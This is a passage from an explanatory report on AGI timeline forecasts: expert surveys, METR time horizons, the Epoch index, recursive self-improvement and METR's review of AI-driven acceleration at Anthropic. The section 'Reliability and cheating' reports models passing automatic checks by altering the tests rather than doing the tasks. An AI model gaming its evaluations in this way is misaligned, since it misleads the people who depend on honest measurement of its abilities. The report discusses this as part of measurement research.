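However, "current AI approaches" meant something different at the time. OpenAI previewed o1 while the panel was at work, and DeepSeek released R1 only two months before the report came out, so many respondents had seen little of what reinforcement learning with automatic checks could do. Some were probably judging something close to the strict claim. The survey also predates GPT-5 and the coding agents that changed Karpathy's opinion in December 2025. The survey is good evidence that most academic researchers doubted scaling in early 2025, but poor evidence of what they think now.

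In a newer and much smaller poll, the news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods are enough, and 26% thought they might be. The fall from 76% to 52% does not show a trend, because the questions and samples differ, and sampling error alone in a poll this size is about ten percentage points either way.

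Some researchers in the poll doubt that scaling is enough but still say AGI is near or already here. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. These groups total 68 of the 103 researchers, and 54 said a breakthrough is needed, so at least 19 people must have given both answers. Unless they think AGI exists and still needs a breakthrough, they expect the breakthrough within five years.

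### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP asks the same panel new questions every month, so it can track changes of opinion more closely than an occasional survey can. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

The panel includes experts from outside AI research. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. An economist may know little about training methods but a lot about how long new technologies take to spread.

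Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that panelists made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 human performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A laboratory's internal system would not count, however capable, so the AGI that Altman forecast for the end of 2026 could exist without meeting this definition. A footnote describes AGI differently, as a system that beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

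Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. Panelists then gave the year this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Without the condition, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving is later than 2050. Someone who held exactly the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 75%). If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% around 2057. The same arithmetic gives a 20% chance by 2039, so even on these views AGI in the 2030s is a real possibility.

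The panelists had to forecast a vote as well as the technology. If a company released a system in 2035 that met the definition, but half the panel disputed this until 2040, the correct forecast would be 2040. Such a delay is likely, given how much people already disagree about whether AGI is here, but no one knows how long it would last.

Readers can easily misunderstand a forecast of what panelists will say, as happened with an earlier LEAP question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario. It corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who gives the scenario only a 5% chance could still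 expect 23% of her colleagues to choose it.

The panel's experts also disagreed a lot, which the median does not show. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even so, the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

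Anyone can join Metaculus and change their forecast at any time, so its figures are not tied to a fieldwork date. Its February 2026 median of 2033 is for a question decided by four tests rather than a vote. A single system must pass as a person in a long conversation with expert judges, assemble a complicated model car, pass an exam across many academic subjects, and solve a set of programming problems. These tests are easier to check than whether a system matches professionals in every occupation. However, the forecasters are self-selected, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to spend time on the question.

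### Why the dates are later than those of laboratory leaders

Differences in definition explain some, but not all, of the gap. HLMI includes physical work, and Amodei's powerful AI could arrive years before a robot that can install a kitchen. However, LEAP leaves out physical work and still has a later median than the AI Impacts survey, while Metaculus includes a robotics test and has a much earlier one. Hassabis also has a very demanding definition of AGI and expects it by late 2029.

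The AI Impacts figures were also 21 months old when they were published. In October 2025, AI Impacts was still describing the 2024 results as coming soon, and they appeared in September 2026. The HLMI date had moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys. At that rate, it would have reached 2034 or 2035 by September 2026. This is only a rough illustration, since opinions may not have kept moving at the same rate, but the delay could account for several years of the gap. It can't explain the LEAP results, because those experts answered in spring 2026.

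Most of the people in these surveys have never used an unreleased model, but this probably matters little for forecasts as long-range as LEAP's. The superforecasters, who have no special access either, gave a slightly earlier date than the experts.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind, may also play a part. A question about whether something will happen "before 2100" gives respondents a distant year before they have thought of their own. Panelists may also stick to their earlier answers. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

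These small changes could mean that most panelists saw little in those nine months to change their long-term view. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* also notes that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. If the experts are similarly slow to revise their long-term forecasts, 2050 is probably later than the evidence they already had would support.

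## Forecasts drawn from measured trends

Forecasters can measure what AI systems do and extend the trend instead of relying on researchers' opinions. The measure they use most is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If horizons keep growing at one of the rates METR has measured, a model will first be able to complete a month-long programming task half the time between January 2027 and April 2028. It is much less clear how close such a model would be to AGI, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs and nearly all involve software.

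### Biological anchors

Current forecasts of this kind grew out of older ones that started from computing power. The best known of those older forecasts is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when somebody could afford it.

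Cotra based her estimates of the required computation on biology. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a person learns for about 30 years (10⁹ seconds) before becoming fully skilled, then a lifetime's learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. A much higher estimate, about 10⁴¹ operations, is all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra spread her probability over these two estimates and several in between, and combined them with projections of chip prices, training efficiency and spending. Her median forecast was around 2050.

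The highest of these figures is 10¹⁷ times the lowest, so the date depended heavily on how she weighted the anchors. If affordable computation grows tenfold every three years, raising the requirement by a factor of 10¹⁰ delays the forecast by 30 years.

In 2022 Cotra moved her median from 2050 to about 2040 because she had adopted a lower bar, AI that could automate AI research, and had seen no clear sign that the gains from larger networks were stopping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". That is much sooner than her earlier forecasts, but it is a reading of some of the evidence, not a new median.

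### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra's method used computing power as a stand-in for ability. METR tests ability directly with a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. The tasks in the original study took people between one second and 16 hours.

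METR then gives the same tasks to a model, inside a scaffold that lets it use tools. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the model attempts each task six times, for a total of about a thousand runs. METR uses an automatic check to determine whether each run succeeded.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. If t is the length of a task in human time, the curve gives the chance of success as

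p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β·log₂(t/h)))

where β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half. Suppose a model has h = 12 hours and β = 0.7. It should complete about 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

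That supports an objection in *The latest AI scaling graph*, where Marcus argued in 2025 that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty. Something other than length clearly determines whether GPT-5 succeeds on a particular task, though length still predicts average success well enough to show a trend.

### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
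|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
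| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

These figures do not all come from the same version of the test. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, which raised GPT-5's to 3 hours 34 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting its statistical model had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

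The intervals become much wider towards the bottom of the table because METR ran short of hard tasks. To locate the 50% point, it needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems METR had, which left little evidence of where the model's ability ended. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks as unreliable.

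The original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), reported that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. In the January 2026 data, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. This pattern is consistent with accelerating progress, but the estimate from 2024 uses the fewest models and depends most on the newest ones, whose horizons are the least certain.

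Two statistical checks suggest that the acceleration is real. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4 and o1, when horizons doubled about every six months. From o1 to Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every three and a half months, even though difficulty rose faster with task length in that range. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the doubling time over this later period was still a little under five months.

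The other check concerns METR's estimates of how long each task takes a human, which METR treats as exact even if few people attempted the task or nobody finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Multiplying every task's length by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

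### Extending the line

Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. A full-time month of work is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon must double 3.8 times (log₂ 13.9) to reach it. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, this would take 338 days, until January 2027. If it doubles every four months, it would reach a month in May 2027, and if it doubles every seven months, in April 2028.

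The table also shows when the same trend line reaches a 2,000-hour working year, and when it reaches a month's work at 80% reliability, assuming the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

| Doubling time | A month's work, 50% success | A month's work, 80% success | A year's work, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |
| 4 months | May 2027 | January 2028 | July 2028 |
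| 7 months | April 2028 | June 2029 | May 2030 |

Each date assumes that the 12-hour starting point is right. With four-month doublings, starting from the high end of its confidence interval would move the forecast from May 2027 to July 2026, and the low end would move it to October 2027. The choice between doubling times shifts the dates about as much.

The calculation also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR defends this on the grounds that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowing, and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential and can't be used to locate the ceiling. This is a good reason not to guess a ceiling, but there could still be one. Growth could also be faster if AI begins to speed up its own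 development.

A further assumption is that the step from 12 to 24 hours is about as hard as the step from 80 to 160. Fithian's result shows that increasing human time by the same multiple has not always been equally hard. When METR made these measurements, few existing tasks were long enough to test the later steps. The calculation also depends on computing power, data and money continuing to grow as before, and on nobody deliberately slowing development.

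### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A separate measure helps show whether the recent speed-up is specific to METR's tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, fitted so that 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) is as close as possible to the models' actual scores. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests they did take. The scale has no natural zero, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

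GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the index, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. More recent estimates are close to the faster rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024 and a rate of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index.

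The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts points on the index into time horizons with a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, horizons would double every seven and a half months at 8 points a year and every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, very close to METR's seven and four months. The agreement is partly to be expected, because the rule comes from models that METR tested, but Epoch AI found the change of slope in its own data. The agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, and it favours four months over 89 days as the current doubling time.

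Forecasters also use the conversion to estimate horizons that METR can't measure. Naam reports that Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the most powerful available models. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time would give about 30 hours by late November, and a four-month doubling time about 60. Todd's estimate is closer to the slower trend, but the 12-hour starting point is so uncertain that this is weak evidence against the faster one.

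Whether the faster slope lasts depends partly on what caused it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that OpenAI's published figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A developer can raise reinforcement learning from a small share of its computing to a large one only once, so that source of growth could fade. But pretraining has improved markedly again since GPT-5.3 and may replace it. The evidence for both the pretraining stall and the recovery comes from a single graph. Zvi reports that Toby Ord, a researcher who has written on the limits of scaling, suspects the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits it tested on little held-out data.

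### Reliability and cheating

Critics often ask why METR emphasises 50% success, since a programmer who failed at half her assignments would not keep her job for long. METR answers that higher success rates are difficult to measure. A 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same of horizons at higher success rates.

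Even if the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, the 80% horizon reaches any given length later. If it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, the delay is two doublings, or eight months at the four-month doubling rate. The delay for the 99% horizon would be much longer. On the example curve with β = 0.7, the 99% horizon is more than six doublings below the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about seven or eight minutes.

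Cheating makes the figures harder to interpret. A model may pass the automatic check without doing the task, for example by altering the test. METR looks for such runs with software and by hand, and several people review them before it settles the score. Suppose in ten runs on 16-hour tasks a model completes the task four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if METR leaves those runs out. The 50% horizon could therefore be below or above 16 hours, depending on how METR scores cheating. In June 2026 METR obtained three different values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using different scoring methods, and did not regard the figures as robust.

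### Tidy tasks and untidy work

The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own account of the differences. A program can score every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to manage a limited resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers on a large scale.

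METR accepts most of this description. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running a check. It also notes that its human completion times come from newcomers, who lack the background knowledge that someone gains from months on a project. A task that METR rates at two hours might take an experienced employee much less time.

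METR argues that the rate of growth carries over to other tasks even where the level doesn't. Its 2025 follow-up found similar exponential trends, with very different time horizons, in areas including self-driving and general computer use. This defence is stronger than Witkin allows. If untidy work follows the same curve from a lower start, the forecast is still useful, but AI will reach the predicted level on that work a fixed number of doublings later.

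Figures from inside the laboratories now allow a partial test. Naam calculates that the longest real research tasks AI completes 80% of the time are about 9 minutes long at Google and, after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Converting the ECI into METR-style horizons gives estimates 41 and 33 times longer. Naam notes that METR already knew that specialists work faster than the people it hires, but that estimates put this difference at no more than about ten times. He also argues that the gap between the laboratory and benchmark horizons is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

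OpenAI's data support him at an 80% success rate but much less at 50%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. A logistic curve through each month's two points puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October.

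This calculation is rough, and the 80% values are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the data. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given its agents different kinds of task as the models improved. But if the pattern is real, METR's finding that the two horizons grow together does not hold for everyday research. Agents would be much more likely than before to finish long tasks, but almost as likely to fail at short ones. A company could safely use such agents widely only if people checked the results.

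### What horizon would amount to AGI

Even an accurate forecast of horizons would not give a date for AGI, because there is no agreement on how long a horizon AGI requires. A month-long horizon across office work might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, but no horizon measured on programming tasks would meet Hassabis's. Requiring a year-long horizon instead of a month-long one adds 3.6 doublings, which delays the date by between ten months and two years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* disputed readings of the original study as confirmation of AGI within five years, and argued that the study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job, and it expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

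METR has begun to test models on work that depends on judgement. On 20 November 2026 it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

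Choosing a research direction depends on the same kind of judgement, and an automatic check can't quickly reward a good choice. So a model could reach a month-long horizon on well-specified programming in 2027 and still need people to decide what it should work on. METR would have to measure judgement repeatedly before anyone could say how fast that gap is closing.

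## Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

A trend fitted to past results gives dates that are too late if AI has since begun to speed up AI research. Suppose a milestone is 24 months away at the old pace of progress. If the pace has doubled, the milestone is 12 months away, and if the pace doubles again after six months, the milestone arrives nine months from now. Forecasts that extend the newest trends, such as the 89-day doubling of time horizons, already reflect part of any speed-up, so adjusting them for AI's help would count that part twice.

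In November 2026, after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, then moved its forecasts earlier, in some cases by years. But Anthropic kept most of the key evidence out of the published report, and forecasters disagree about whether the speed-up will grow.

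### A simple model of the feedback

If each new model does more of the work of building the next one, the next one arrives sooner and does even more of the work on its own successor. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round would leave less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor.

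A short formula shows when this loop compounds and when it fades. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of training compute. The growth rate of A is

g = k · L^a · E^(1−a) · A^(−b)

where L is research labour, from people and AI together, and E is the computing power available for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to experiments. The exponent b is how much harder new ideas become to find as the algorithms improve, and k is a constant.

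Suppose better algorithms produce better AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A^m. If the laboratory adds no computing power for experiments, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(am − b). Progress therefore speeds up if am is greater than b and slows down if it is smaller. The table uses invented values, with b = 0.5 and a first doubling that takes a year.

| Weight of labour (a) | Growth of AI labour (m) | am − b | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
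|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 |

With a = 0.5 and m = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months, so some factor it leaves out would have to stop them. Lowering a to 0.25 removes the acceleration entirely, even though the AI researchers are just as good, because they spend more of their time waiting for experiments.

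However, laboratories keep buying chips. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, assumes that computing power triples every year and has a weight of about 0.45 in the input to research. The growth in computing power alone would then multiply that input by about 1.6 a year.

### What laboratories measure

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. This does not mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also think, write and run experiments. Kwa assumes that they used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic formula gives a researcher uplift of 8^0.5, or 2.83, meaning that a researcher now achieves in a day what used to take almost three. The result hardly changes if Kwa treats coding and other work as close substitutes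 or as complements.

The extra code may be worth less than the old code. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful code has risen only 4.4 times and the uplift is about 2. Staff may also be writing programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks", and they make AI look more valuable than it is, because nobody would have spent the time it appears to save. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

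Staff give higher figures when asked directly. In a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic employees typically estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that AI was very unlikely to have been as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the normal speed. In a survey by METR (2026), users of AI tools reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work and 3 times in speed.

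People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The trial used much weaker models, and some of the programmers had little experience with them, but their mistake is a reason to give every self-report less weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse.

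Anthropic also tracks how much of its research work Claude leads under human supervision. In September it reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though its own models made the ratings. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The forecast relies on only six months of data, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

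### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A laboratory's staff can work much faster without its models improving much faster. METR therefore tried to measure the pace of model improvement itself, and published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

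Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth.

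| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. Brinsa explains that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

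METR offered two possible explanations for why the estimate is lower when it includes all developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR also warned that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is Anthropic catching up. Epoch AI's industry-wide index supports this, since the best score on it has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024.

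However, Epoch AI can only score models that outsiders can use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's 1.7 because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Zvi writes that one could argue from the released models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then went back to its old pace. The unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more likely, but outsiders can't check their scores.

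### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas.

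In informal Slack polls, where staff voted with emoji, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if the votes were accurate, AI development may not have sped up as much, because researchers still have to wait for training runs and the extra ideas they test may fail.

METR found that AI mostly assisted researchers and could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. Researchers told METR there were "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a similar judgement from Amodei on 30 November, that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

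AI's contribution would also be smaller if the overall acceleration were smaller. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, an overall pace of 1.9 times means an AI speed-up of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times. With the estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers, the same calculation gives about 1.3. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's main estimate therefore implies a speed-up well above his range, while the lower estimate implies one close to the top of it.

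### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the things METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

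METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in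 the coming weeks".

His argument has some force, because competitors would value a list of the methods that doubled a company's pace. It is weaker for summary figures, such as how much of the acceleration came from AI, which competitors could hardly copy. Anthropic's earlier public account also understated the acceleration. In August, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the company exceeded that. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

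The factor of two is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. It is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, though it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

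On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a document saying, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the announcement is partly a forecast, so it cannot independently confirm METR's measurement.

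### How the AI Futures Model produces dates

The AI Futures Project uses a simulation to turn such measurements into dates. It tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In the simulation, AI speeds up those gains as it improves. The project's researchers must decide how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. A company has an automated coder when it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

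At first they worked this out from METR's time horizons, by choosing the horizon an automated coder would need and estimating how much effective compute would produce it. But nobody knows the right horizon, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

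In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means no help. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028 for an automated coder.

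The authors also used the revenue of AI companies to set the amount of effective compute needed. Revenue depends on what customers will pay for, so a developer can't raise it just by tuning a model to a test, though prices and competition also affect it. Kokotajlo got quite similar dates from horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the success of recent coding agents had been making all three grow quickly.

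| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
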